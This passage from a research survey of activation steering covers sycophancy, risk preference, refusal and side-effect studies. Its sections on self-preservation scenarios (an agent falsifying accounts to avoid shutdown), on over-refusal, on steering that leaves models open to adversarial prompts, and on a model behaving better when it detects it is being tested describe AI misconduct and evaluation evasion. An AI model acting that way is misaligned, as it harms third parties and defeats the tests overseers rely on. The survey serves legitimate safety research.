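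Some of the overlap between the two directions may come from the effect that any follow-up message has on the activations, rather than from changing an answer, because both directions compare a conversation that has a follow-up message with one that doesn't. Lee (2026) reports a related problem in *Room to Reconsider*. The directions for abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones had a cosine similarity of 0.785, but shuffling the labels gave values of 0.6 to 0.9, and Lee withdrew the measurement.

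Lee's steering experiment gives more direct evidence of a trade-off. The user's pushback contained no evidence at all, yet it sometimes prompted the model to fix a mistake. In Qwen3-4B, steering cut yielding from 6.1% of right answers to none, and also cut corrections from 13.8% of wrong answers to 1.5%. The final accuracy hid both changes. If $a$ is the accuracy before pushback, $k$ the yielding rate and $c$ the correction rate, pushback changes accuracy by

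$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k.$$

With $a$ at 66%, as in Lee's main runs on this model, pushback raises accuracy by about 0.7 points without steering and 0.5 with it. The corrections lost to steering almost exactly offset the right answers it saved. Lee also tried steering only when a probe predicted that the first answer was right. In Qwen3-4B, this raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 when the decision to steer was based on whether the first answer was actually right.

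The model had to give these answers immediately, which probably makes the trade-off look worse. When Lee raised the reply limit from 96 to 1,024 tokens, the share of wrong answers that Qwen3-4B corrected without steering rose from 12.3% to 43.2%, while yielding rose only from 8.4% to 13.6%. With the longer replies, a probe trained on corrections no longer helped to predict yielding, so an edit might more easily change one without the other. Lee didn't test steering in this model with long replies.

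Steering individual attention heads seems to avoid much of the trade-off. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict yielding. The best probe on Gemma 3 4B's residual stream was 99.6% accurate, but steering there had erratic effects. Steering a few selected heads lowered yielding from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama 3.2 3B. The paper doesn't report how steering changed the correction rate, but its accuracy figures imply that the rate rose from about 24% to 39% in Gemma and fell only from about 25% to 22% in Llama. Steering Llama's heads along random directions also lowered yielding, to 42.7%, so part of the reduction in Llama wasn't specific to the learned direction.

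### Steering towards a critical persona

An engineer can add a vector for a critical role instead of subtracting one for sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches, using ready-made vectors for a Skeptic, a Judge and a Devil's Advocate. Each vector was the model's average activation in the role minus its average as an ordinary assistant. In the main test, the user stated a philosophical opinion and the model chose between two answers, one of which matched that opinion. On average, adding one of the three role vectors shifted the model's preference for the matching answer 68% as much as subtracting sycophancy did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B.

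The table shows the percentage-point change in how often each model chose the matching answer, and the results of a separate check on 16 factual claims.

| Edit | Gemma (59.7% before) | Qwen (84% before) | Correct facts, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract sycophancy vector | −8.9 | −20.9 | 16 of 16 |
| Add Skeptic | −9.6 | −18.1 | 16 of 16 |
| Add Judge | −9.3 | −4.4 | 16 of 16 |
| Add Devil's Advocate | −8.7 | −16.6 | 13 of 16, 3 unclear |

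All four edits left Gemma at 50% to 51%, the score expected if the user's opinion had no influence. This doesn't prove independent judgement, because each question appeared with its answers in both orders, so a model that always picked option A would also score 50%. Gemma had a 93% bias towards option A.

The factual check used eight true claims and eight false ones, and found no sign that the Skeptic, the Judge or plain subtraction made Qwen contrarian about facts. An earlier keyword count had suggested that the personas were safer, with 13 correct replies for the Skeptic, 14 for the Judge and 9 for subtraction. But that count missed some correct answers, including a subtraction reply that explicitly agreed that 2+2=4. An AI reviewer regraded the replies and found no difference between the three edits. However, the reviewer knew which edit had produced each reply, and a storage limit had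 cut most of the replies off at 500 characters. Sixteen claims are also too few to detect a loss as small as the one Buchan measured.

A role's name doesn't reliably predict its vector's effect. Adding the Contrarian vector reduced agreement in Gemma, but in Qwen it had to be subtracted to do so. Adding vectors for agreeable roles such as Peacekeeper didn't reliably increase agreement. In Qwen, random vectors of the same length also weakened the preference for the user's answer, by 0.76 on average, compared with 1.70 to 2.27 for the three critical roles. Some of the apparent benefit therefore came from disturbing the model.

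### Tests that tell less flattery from more contrariness

| Test | Less flattery | More contrariness |
|---|---|---|
| User makes a false claim | Model disagrees more often | Model disagrees more often |
| User objects to a right answer without evidence | Model keeps its answer | Model keeps its answer |
| User makes a true claim | Model still agrees | Model disagrees more often |
| User gives good evidence against a wrong answer | Model corrects itself | Model keeps its wrong answer |
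| User takes each side of a matter of taste | Model's view doesn't depend on the user's | Model opposes whichever side the user takes |

The first two tests, which sycophancy studies run most often, can't distinguish between the outcomes. The other three need to use the same edit at the same strength and include some prompts that put no social pressure on the model.

Graders should judge the model's final answer, because opening words and keywords can mislead. In Lee's tests with long replies, OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right" but abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, found that keyword matching understated how often two small models gave way, by about 18 and 24 percentage points. For example, if the right answer is Mars, the reply "it's not Mars, it's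 Venus" contains the keyword but rejects the answer. Aamir and Bin Adil also separated replies that dropped an answer without giving another from those that switched to a wrong one. Hedged replies need their own category. In *Beacon* (2025), steering reduced openly emotional agreement, but the remaining errors were increasingly cautious versions of the same deference.

Experimenters need to test the direction itself on questions they didn't use to compute it. Aamir and Bin Adil measured how often a case of yielding had a higher coefficient than a case of holding firm; chance would give 50%. In a pilot, the rate was 81% on the examples used to compute the direction and 53% on new questions. With more data, it reached only 58% in one model and 55% in the other. The same procedure perfectly detected whether a prompt contained pushback, so the method worked. But neither model had a usable direction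 for yielding at the point measured. Steering along such a direction might still lower the agreement rate, as random vectors did in Qwen.

Developers can also build the balance into their training examples. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes training pairs made from trivia questions, in which the user believes the wrong answer in one version and the right answer in the other. The preferred reply corrects the first user and agrees with the second, so a model that always disagreed would fail half the examples.

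## From suppressed caution to risk-taking

Weakening a model's caution can overshoot, as weakening its flattery can, but the results are harder to interpret. If a model gives riskier answers after an edit, the edit may have removed its caution, made it favor risky options, or made its answers stop depending on the question.

Suppose a model can take 50 dollars for certain or toss a fair coin for a chance at 100 dollars, which is also worth 50 dollars on average. A cautious model nearly always takes the sure 50 dollars, and a risk-seeking model nearly always tosses the coin. If an edit removes the caution and nothing else, the model becomes indifferent and tosses the coin about half the time. But a model that answers at random also tosses it about half the time, and one that always picks the first option can appear risk-seeking if the toss is listed first.

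Varying the sure amount distinguishes these cases. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that someone would accept in its place. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, give the usual rule that someone is risk-averse if their certainty equivalent is below the gamble's average value, risk-neutral if it is equal, and risk-seeking if it is above. The table shows what models with certainty equivalents of 35, 50 and 65 would choose.

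| Sure amount offered | Cautious (35) | Indifferent to risk (50) | Risk-seeking (65) | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Toss | Toss | Toss | Either |
| 40 | Sure amount | Toss | Toss | Either |
| 50 | Sure amount | Either | Toss | Either |
| 60 | Sure amount | Sure amount | Toss | Either |
| 80 | Sure amount | Sure amount | Sure amount | Either |

Only the risk-seeking model gives up a sure 60 for a coin toss worth 50 on average, so that offer tests for overshoot. The offers of 20 and 80 test for coherence, because the three coherent models make the same choice on each. Without these extra offers, a developer who sees the model go from choosing the coin toss 10% of the time to 50% can't tell whether the edit removed the caution exactly or broke the model.

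### A vector for risk preference

Zhu and colleagues built a steering vector from the choices of Google's open model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They showed the model two gambles at a time, each with some chance of winning 0, 50 or 100 dollars. After each choice, they kept the gamble the model picked and replaced the other with a new random one. Across 3,000 choices, the gambles the model favoured tended to last longer.

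The method turns these choices into a preference score $\pi$ for every gamble. It assumes that the model picks a new gamble $z'$ over the current one $z$ with probability

$$\frac{\pi(z')}{\pi(z) + \pi(z')}.$$

The model should therefore choose a gamble with three times the score of the alternative 75% of the time. Under that assumption, the share of the 3,000 steps that land on each kind of gamble is proportional to its score. Zhu and colleagues then asked the model how appealing each gamble was, recorded its activations, and fitted a linear regression to predict the scores from them. They scaled the regression weights to length 1 and used them as the steering vector, so it is closer to a probe direction than to a difference in means.

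The scores measure the model's preference for a gamble, which isn't quite the same as its preference for risk. A 90% chance of 100 dollars appeals to both cautious and reckless players. Adding the vector may therefore increase gambling by making any gamble more attractive, without increasing the model's preference for risk.

For comparison, they fitted a second vector to the same activations, using the model's stated maximum price for each gamble. A third vector was the average difference between activations for words like "danger" and words like "safety". The two regression vectors had a correlation of −0.63 at layer 1, 0.04 at layer 10 and 0.64 at layer 41, so the sign of "risk preference" in the earliest layer depended on how the experimenters had measured it.

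#### Choices between gambles and sure amounts

Zhu and colleagues tested the vectors on four choices from research on human decisions.

| Gamble | Sure alternative | Average value of the gamble | Risk-neutral choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning $4,000 | Win $3,000 | $3,200 | Gamble |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | Win $5 | $5 | Either |
| 80% chance of losing $4,000 | Lose $3,000 | −$3,200 | Sure loss |
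| 5% chance of losing $100 | Lose $5 | −$5 | Either |

Adding either regression vector made the model more likely to gamble, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The vector from risk and safety words had little effect. Zhu and colleagues chose the best layer for each vector using the same four gambles they tested it on, so the effects are probably somewhat larger than they would be on new gambles.

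These results show that the sign of the vector mattered, but not how strong the model's preferences were after steering. The paper plots the change in each probability from its unsteered value, so a rise of 30 points could take a model from 20% to indifference at 50%, or from 60% to a strong preference at 90%. The four choices also aren't equally good evidence of risk-seeking. A model that always takes the 80% chance of $4,000 may be risk-neutral, whereas one that always takes the 80% chance of losing $4,000 is risk-seeking. People often gamble when facing such a loss but are cautious when the same odds apply to a gain, so "risk-seeking" may not be a single trait even in humans.

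A smaller model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, chose the gamble every time before steering, and the vectors hardly changed that. The published example prompt lists the gamble as option A, so the result could reflect either an extreme preference for risk or a bias toward answering "A". A larger Gemma 2 model showed that bias in the tests of critical personas.

#### Ratings of everyday risks

The same vectors also changed how risky Gemma-2-9B-Instruct rated everyday activities. The model rated 150 of them, such as bungee jumping and betting on horse races, from 1 (not risky) to 7 (extremely risky). Steering towards risk-seeking lowered its ratings, and steering towards risk aversion raised them.

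A lower rating is better evidence of lost caution than of a taste for risk, since someone who believes the ice is thick will walk across it without enjoying danger. The ratings and the choices also seem to depend on different parts of the network, because the vector from the 3,000 choices had its strongest effect on ratings at layer 8 and on gambles at layer 39.

The model's sentences give a similar impression, although the paper prints only a few. At the strongest risk-seeking setting, the same vector led the model to describe stealing a cable connection as "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts, but the model still called cheating in an exam "a very bad idea". It had become more lenient without approving of either. In one example, the price-based vector had the opposite of its intended effect. The model called riding a motorcycle "absolutely amazing" when Zhu and colleagues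 steered it towards risk aversion, and "rewarding but risky" when they steered it towards risk-seeking.

### A gambling test with no reversal

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found no such opposite effects when they steered Gemma 3 4B on gambling and investment questions. Their direction represented whether an earlier gain or loss was settled or still open, rather than caution. People tend to take more risk when a loss is still open, perhaps to win the money back, and less once it is settled. If the model behaved similarly, steering it towards "settled" and towards "open" should have moved its bets in opposite directions.

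The direction was the difference in means between 756 matched pairs of prompts at layer 18. It detected the distinction well, as the settled version had the higher coefficient in 91% of validation pairs and in 81% of pairs among the gambling and investment questions. Walsh and Barkett then steered the model at the last token of 648 such questions, each of which asked for a wager in Swiss francs and a risk score.

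Pushing towards "settled" at strengths from 50 to 150 raised the mean wager by 7 to 15 francs. Pushing the other way, at −50, also raised it, by 7.22 francs among replies that gave exactly two numbers, as the prompt required, and by 11.80 francs among all replies with an extractable answer. If the effect depended on the sign, the mean wager should have fallen at −50.

The median change was zero at every strength, so the small rise in the mean at −50 doesn't show that the model generally became bolder. If nine wagers out of ten stay the same and the tenth rises by 72 francs, the mean change is 7.2 francs and the median change is zero. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the changes, so even the sign of the average effect is uncertain.

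Badly formatted replies make the numbers even less reliable. At −50, 222 of the 648 replies did not contain exactly two numbers. If a program reads the wrong number from such a reply, damaged output can look like a larger bet. The drop from 11.80 to 7.22 suggests that these replies may account for some of the apparent increase.

A correlation in the unsteered model was also misleading. Bets were 84 francs higher for each standard deviation increase in the coefficient. After Walsh and Barkett controlled for the kind of prompt, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant. Prompts that produced high coefficients also drew larger bets, but the coefficient itself seems to have had little influence on bet size.

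Walsh and Barkett's result is weak evidence against the risk-preference vector, because the two experiments tested different things. Zhu and colleagues fitted their vector to the model's own choices and added it at every token. Walsh and Barkett derived their direction from a fact about the situation and applied it at one layer and one token position in a smaller model. Their result does show that subtracting a risk-related direction can leave a model's level of caution unchanged.

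### Self-preservation under threat

Most dangerous decisions have no average value that marks the neutral choice. For *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 scenarios in which an AI system faces a crisis, such as a superior competitor or its owner's bankruptcy. In their sample scenario, an agent that prepares a company's accounts can report a loss, which may close the company and shut down the agent, or alter the figures to show a profit. In each scenario, the safe option is lawful and ethical, while the risky one protects the agent at other people's expense.

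They built a self-preservation vector using Anthropic's method for persona vectors and added it to each model's activations while the model generated its answer. The table shows how often three models chose the risky option at different vector strengths.

| Model | −4 | −2 | 0 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.8% | 3.1% | 8.8% | 29.2% | 32.5% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 4.8% | 7.1% |
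| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5.2% | 6.6% | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 9.0% |

The sign had the expected effect overall, though the effect was large only in Qwen. Qwen's rate fell from 32.5% to 21.5% at +4, but this is weak evidence that caution returned, because over 60% of its outputs at that strength repeated themselves endlessly, as did over 30% at +3.

The meaning of the fall depends on whether the percentages include outputs that never finished. At +4, fewer than 40 outputs in 100 gave a proper answer. If the percentages include unfinished outputs, and a repeating output never counts as a choice, then 21.5 outputs in 100 chose the risky option, which is more than half of the proper answers. The same calculation gives at least 46% at +3. In that case, the model's preference for the risky option could have stayed the same or grown while its ability to finish an answer collapsed. If the percentages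 cover only finished answers, the preference did weaken.

Lu and colleagues warn that a large strength in either direction can cause repetition, so the low rates at −4 may also include some failed outputs. The paper gives figures for repetition only for Qwen at +3 and +4.

Even a clear rise in risky choices wouldn't show that the model is risk-seeking, because "risky" here means harmful to others. The risky option is also the one that avoids shutdown, so an agent that was very cautious about its own survival would choose it more often. The vector appears to make survival weigh more relative to ethics and the law, which is worrying but isn't the opposite of caution.

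The averages also don't show how the choices were distributed. A rate of 29.2% could mean that Qwen sometimes chose the risky option in every scenario, or that it always chose it in 292 of them and never in the rest. Repeating each scenario many times would show which. Prompts had a larger effect than the vector. A reminder that completing the mission mattered most and that shutdown would make this impossible raised Qwen's rate from 8.2% to 46.4%.

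The test can't detect overshoot in the negative direction. The opposite of self-preservation might be an agent that abandons its work or asks for shutdown when nobody has threatened it. Such an agent would get a perfect score because the choice that leads to shutdown is always the safe one in these scenarios. A developer who plans to subtract the vector would need some scenarios where nobody is harmed if the agent keeps running or helped if it shuts down.

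### Weaker refusals

A model over-refuses when it declines a harmless request because the request resembles a harmful one. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, give the example of someone who wants to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They applied five steering methods to four chat models with up to 8 billion parameters. Most of the methods made the models answer more of these harmless requests while largely continuing to refuse openly harmful ones. But all four models became easier to manipulate with adversarial prompts, which are designed to get around safeguards.

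This happened even when Goyal and Daumé included refusals of harmful requests in the training data to protect that behaviour. The methods that most reduced over-refusal were often the ones that most weakened resistance to adversarial prompts.

The pattern suggests that the boundary has shifted. Suppose a model refuses any request whose coefficient along a refusal direction is above 3, and an engineer subtracts 2.5 from that coefficient.

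| Request | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 10, refuses | 7.5, refuses |
| Harmful but disguised | 5, refuses | 2.5, answers |
| Prop knife for a play | 4, refuses | 1.5, answers |
| Cake recipe | −4, answers | −6.5, answers |

The edit fixes the reply about the prop knife, and the model still refuses the openly harmful request, so a standard safety check would find nothing wrong. But the model now answers the disguised request, because it lay close to the harmless ones in activation space. In Goyal and Daumé's plots of activations, adversarial versions of harmful requests lay much nearer to harmless requests than the plain versions did, which supports this explanation.

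If these models had acquired an opposite trait, such as eagerness to help with harmful projects, they should also have answered many more of the openly harmful requests. They mostly didn't, so a loss of caution near the boundary is the better explanation. That loss can still be serious, because the people most determined to misuse a model are also the most likely to disguise what they want.

Vectors for other traits can move the boundary too. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models along traits such as openness that weren't explicitly about refusal. If adding a vector made a model less safe, subtracting it tended to make the model safer by roughly the same amount, and vice versa. A push in either direction can move requests across the same boundary, so this symmetry can occur even if the negative end of a direction doesn't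 represent an opposite trait.

### Inhibiting awareness of being tested

A language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and may behave more carefully as a result. Anthropic looked for this effect in Claude Opus 4.6 and described the results in the model's system card, a safety report that accompanies a release. It applied negative steering to several directions associated with evaluation awareness, then ran automated audits, in which another model probes for bad behaviour over many conversations.

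The strength was 0.1, where 1 equals the average length of an activation in the middle layer. This was roughly the strongest setting that kept degenerate or otherwise unusual output negligible, so incoherence is unlikely to explain the results.

Subtracting the direction that contrasted testing with conversation made Claude mention much less often that it might be in a test, and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The steered model misbehaved more than unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but less than unsteered Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other directions and random controls had much smaller effects.

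The largest increases were in cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model and with harmful system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model). Self-preservation and unprompted deception rose less. In separate tests, Claude had opportunities to commit blackmail, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime, and the rates stayed near zero under every edit. Scores for helping to deceive a user and for sycophancy also stayed near zero.

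Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, takes the result to mean that the model misbehaves less when it thinks it is being evaluated. On that reading, the edit exposed the model's usual behaviour by removing a reason for extra care. The increase in misbehaviour fits this interpretation fairly well, because Claude became more willing to go along with other people's harmful aims but rarely pursued any of its own. That looks more like lost caution than a new malicious trait. The direction's labels don't suggest malice either, because the opposite of "this is a test" is "this is a real conversation".

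However, Claude may have continued to behave well partly because it could still recognise an unrealistic scenario, which makes the near-zero rates less reassuring. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words, to look for this awareness when Claude did not mention it. In the blackmail test, the edit substantially reduced the rate of unmentioned awareness, but it remained fairly high.

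The audits also don't prove that the belief about being tested caused the change. Test prompts probably contain more suspicious requests than ordinary conversations. If the examples used to find the direction differed in this way, subtracting it would also have weakened Claude's suspicion of the user, which could have made Claude more cooperative whatever it believed about the test.

Subtracting a fixed amount may also have overshot, leaving Claude's activations further towards "conversation" than they are when it talks to real users. Experimenters could check this by repeating the audits with the affine edit, using real conversations as the reference examples. If misbehaviour still rose, the overshoot could not be the whole explanation. If it rose only when they pushed the coefficient further, the audit would have measured the behaviour of a model in a state that ordinary use doesn't produce.

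## Effects on other abilities and traits, and edits that limit them

An edit that removes flattery without overshooting can still make a model worse at arithmetic or less likely to refuse harmful requests. Off-target effects like these occur mainly because the concept direction overlaps with the directions of other concepts, or because the edit pushes activations outside the range that occurred in training.

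### Overlapping directions and unfamiliar activations

Because the yielding and updating directions overlap, subtracting the yielding direction also removes part of the updating direction. Similarly, subtracting a flattery direction could make a model ruder if that direction overlaps with one for politeness.

The other problem is that steering can push activations outside the small part of activation space that real text produces. If those activations all lay on a circle, for example, a straight line between two of them would pass through the circle's interior, where no real text lands. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared straight-line steering with steering that follows the curve on which natural activations lie. In four settings, following the curve moved the model smoothly from one concept to its neighbours and kept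 its outputs closer to those it produces without an edit than straight-line steering did.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random vector almost never yields an activation that some real prompt could have produced. The theorem covers even tiny pushes, which are usually harmless, so distance from natural activations probably matters more than the lack of an exact match. *Why Steering Works* (2026) explains lost ability by assuming that the further an edit moves an activation from the natural ones, the less reliably the later layers process it. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) hypothesizes that small pushes do little because later layers move a slightly altered activation back towards a natural one, and that steering works when the push is large enough to reach a different region.

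In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) added vectors for 50 behaviours to Llama 3.1 8B at strengths from 1 to 20. As strength increased, trait expression rose to a peak at a low or moderate strength and then fell, while coherence and relevance to the question fell across the whole range. A falling trait score at high strength may therefore only mean that the model can no longer write a sensible reply.

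### Subtracting a trait after training

Anthropic uses the name "persona vectors" for difference-in-means directions that track character traits. Its researchers trained small open models on data that made them evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination (making things up). Some of the data, such as a set of maths problems with wrong answers, had no obvious connection to those traits.

Subtracting the matching persona vector while the trained model generated text reversed the unwanted change, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score.

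In a follow-up experiment, the researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, using 20 rephrased conversations per fact. Accuracy on the new facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more. Subtracting the hallucination vector brought hallucination back to its original level but cut accuracy on the new facts to 37%.

Overlap probably explains part of that loss. Stating a new fact and inventing one both require the model to assert something its original training didn't support, so an edit that discourages one may discourage the other. But MMLU scores also fell substantially, and most of that exam doesn't concern recent events. The edit subtracted a constant vector at every layer, and the effects accumulate, so it may have caused the broader damage by pushing activations outside their usual range.

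### Adding the trait during training

The same researchers got a better result by adding the hallucination vector during training and removing it afterwards, a method they call preventative steering. Hallucination again fell to its original level, but accuracy on the new facts stayed at 79% and the MMLU score hardly changed.

It seems odd that adding a trait could prevent it. Anthropic compares the method to a vaccine, but a small calculation explains it better. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss on the training text. Let $c$ be the coefficient that the model produces by itself along a trait direction, and $\varepsilon$ the amount that the engineer adds. If the training text is easiest to predict at a coefficient of 5, a simplified loss is

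$$L = (c + \varepsilon - 5)^2.$$

A model that starts at $c = 3$ with nothing added will learn to produce 5. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the total is already 5, so training leaves $c$ unchanged, and the model is still at 3 after the engineer removes the added vector. With $\varepsilon = 4$, the total starts at 7, and training lowers $c$ to 1. Removing the vector then leaves the model 2 below its starting point, so preventative steering can overshoot too.

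Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found both parts of this pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on evil replies. They measured the cosine between the evil direction and the change in activations that would most reduce the loss. It was 0.012 without the added vector, a slight push towards evil, and −0.021 with it, a push away. After training with the vector, the model's own coefficient along the evil direction was 7.0 lower than the original model's, whereas ordinary training on the same data had raised it by 5.7.

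Relieving the pressure on the model to change explains only part of the protection, because the loss was lowest at a vector strength of 0.75 but the protection kept improving well beyond that. The evil score, out of 100, fell from 91.7 after ordinary training to 63.3 with the vector at a strength of 1, 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9. At the higher strengths, the vector made the model more evil than the training data did, so training shifted the model's weights in the opposite direction.

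The push away from the trait doesn't fully explain why preventative steering works. When Grant and colleagues deleted the part of the training signal along the evil direction, the method still worked, but less well, and the trait score rose from 23.6 to 43.2 in a shorter run. Preventative steering also failed in some cases, such as Qwen3-4B, where it reduced hallucination only from 99.2 to 98.5.

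Preventative steering can also stop a model from learning harmless habits. Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil replies in capital letters to see whether a model could learn to write in capitals without learning to be evil. At a steering strength of 2, the evil score fell from 91.9 to 37.5, but the share of text in capitals also fell, from 99.4% to 50.8%. Stronger steering prevented nearly all of the evil behavior but also blocked the capitals.

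The method can also weaken traits that the training data would not have strengthened. In the follow-up work, adding a sycophancy or hallucination vector while training on ordinary medical answers lowered both scores from their usual levels to about zero and barely changed MMLU scores. But a sycophancy score of zero doesn't show whether the model stopped at neutral or went past it.

### Traits that change together

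If overlap between directions caused all the interference between traits, making the directions perpendicular would remove it. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tried this in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* with the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions in psychology. They steered two models, with about 8 billion parameters each, toward and away from each trait by equal amounts. A judge model then scored all five traits from 1 to 5.

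The table shows the difference between positive and negative steering in Llama 3 8B, for the intended trait and for whichever other trait changed most.

| Steered trait | Intended effect, original directions | Largest other effect | Intended effect, perpendicular directions | Largest other effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
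| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

With the original directions, steering towards openness changed neuroticism more than it changed openness. Making all five directions perpendicular removed their linear overlap, but most of the interference between traits remained. The change also appeared to reduce fluency, but the comparison may not be exact because Bhandari and colleagues took the fluency scores for the original directions from an earlier paper.

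Perpendicular directions can still interfere because later layers combine them. If a later neuron computes $\max(0,\ c_1 + c_2)$ from the coefficients for two traits, changing either coefficient can change its output, whatever the angle between the directions. Some of the interference may come from the scoring. A judge might mark a warm, confident reply as both agreeable and not neurotic even if the edit affected only one property of the text.

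Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, looked for side effects across 67 behaviours in three models. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a statistically significant side effect. The median side effect changed the judge's score by 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. They kept their edits below the strength at which the text degenerated. Within that range, the choice of direction caused most of the side effects, rather than general disturbance.

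Cosine similarity was a poor guide to which behaviours would change. The best of several similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. No such measure could have predicted all of them, because similarity is symmetric, while steering towards A often affected B differently from how steering towards B affected A. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

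A single pattern, roughly a trade-off between elaborate and terse replies, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. Ong and colleagues estimated how each direction would propagate through later layers, using only text from the unedited model. They correctly predicted the sign of the larger side effects in 68% to 78% of cases, so an engineer could use such forecasts to decide which behaviours to test first.

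### Side effects on safety

In the SteeringSafety benchmark, Siu and colleagues checked edits against 17 datasets covering harmful requests, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty and moral or political judgement. They measured "entanglement", the typical size of the changes outside the area they were steering:

$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2},$$

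where $y_d$ is the unedited score on dataset $d$. Squaring the changes makes improvements count as side effects too, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse.

Reasoning scores were the most stable, with entanglement below 2%. Moral and political judgement changed much more, as did social behaviour, including sycophancy and attempts to prolong the conversation. An engineer who tests the model only on an exam such as MMLU would therefore miss most of these effects. The direction of some effects also varied between models. For example, steering against hallucination that contradicts a supplied text moved Gemma 2 2B's political answers to the left and Llama 3.1 8B's to the right.

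Siu and colleagues normally rejected directions that greatly changed the model's next-token probabilities on everyday instructions. Without this filter, entanglement increased in most cases and often more than doubled. Conditional steering, which applies an edit only when the prompt's activations match a chosen condition, reversed much of this increase. When the goal was to make models answer harmful requests, conditional steering was as effective as unfiltered steering and had fewer side effects.

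But the condition can fail. Questions about bias were so similar to ordinary instructions that the edit switched on too often. Even with conditional steering, reducing hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B left the model partly willing to answer harmful requests and much more explicitly biased.

### How much ability an edit costs

Raising the strength of an edit usually buys a larger change in behaviour at the price of lower ability. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, mapped this trade-off for seven behaviours, steered both ways in four models, which gave 56 cases. Raj chose the strength $\alpha$ with the largest behavioural gain that satisfied

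$$\min_k L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon.$$

Here $L_k$ is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on exam $k$, and $\varepsilon$ is the loss the engineer will accept. The exams were MMLU and two others, on science and common sense. For example, if the interval for an edit's effect on MMLU is −1.8 to 0.8 points, the edit is acceptable when $\varepsilon$ is 3 points but not when it is 1 point.

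Raj then froze each edit and tested it on new questions. An edit passed if it changed the behaviour as intended and stayed within the limit on all three exams.

| Accepted loss | Cases with a usable edit | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The behavioural changes held up well at every budget, so most failures at the 1-point budget came from the exams. Each exam had at most about 1,500 questions, so some of those failures may be sampling noise rather than lost ability, as Raj acknowledges. Raising the budget from 3 points to 5 gained little.

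A budget protects only the abilities it includes. Under the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 10.2 percentage points on average. With only 64 problems, the fall was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%.

The edits' effects on multiple-choice questions also carried over only partly to free writing. In free writing, sycophancy rose and fell as intended, but hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4, whether Raj added or subtracted the direction. An engineer who decided to subtract the direction based on the multiple-choice results would have made the model's open-ended answers slightly worse.

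### Activation capping

Most of these side effects grow with the size of the edit and the number of activations it changes. Activation capping reduces both, because it changes only coefficients that have crossed a threshold $\tau$ and moves them only as far as $\tau$.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) introduced capping to keep chat models in their usual role. They collected replies from models playing up to 275 characters, such as a bard or a ghost, and from the same models acting as ordinary assistants. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the ordinary replies minus the average for the character replies. Coefficients along this axis tended to fall in conversations with emotionally distressed users or about whether the model is conscious. Models were more likely to give harmful replies when the coefficient was low.

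Because a low coefficient was the problem, they set a minimum:

$$a' = a - \min(c - \tau,\ 0)\,u, \qquad c' = \max(c,\ \tau).$$

To weaken a trait such as flattery, an engineer would set a maximum instead:

$$a' = a - \max(c - \tau,\ 0)\,u, \qquad c' = \min(c,\ \tau).$$

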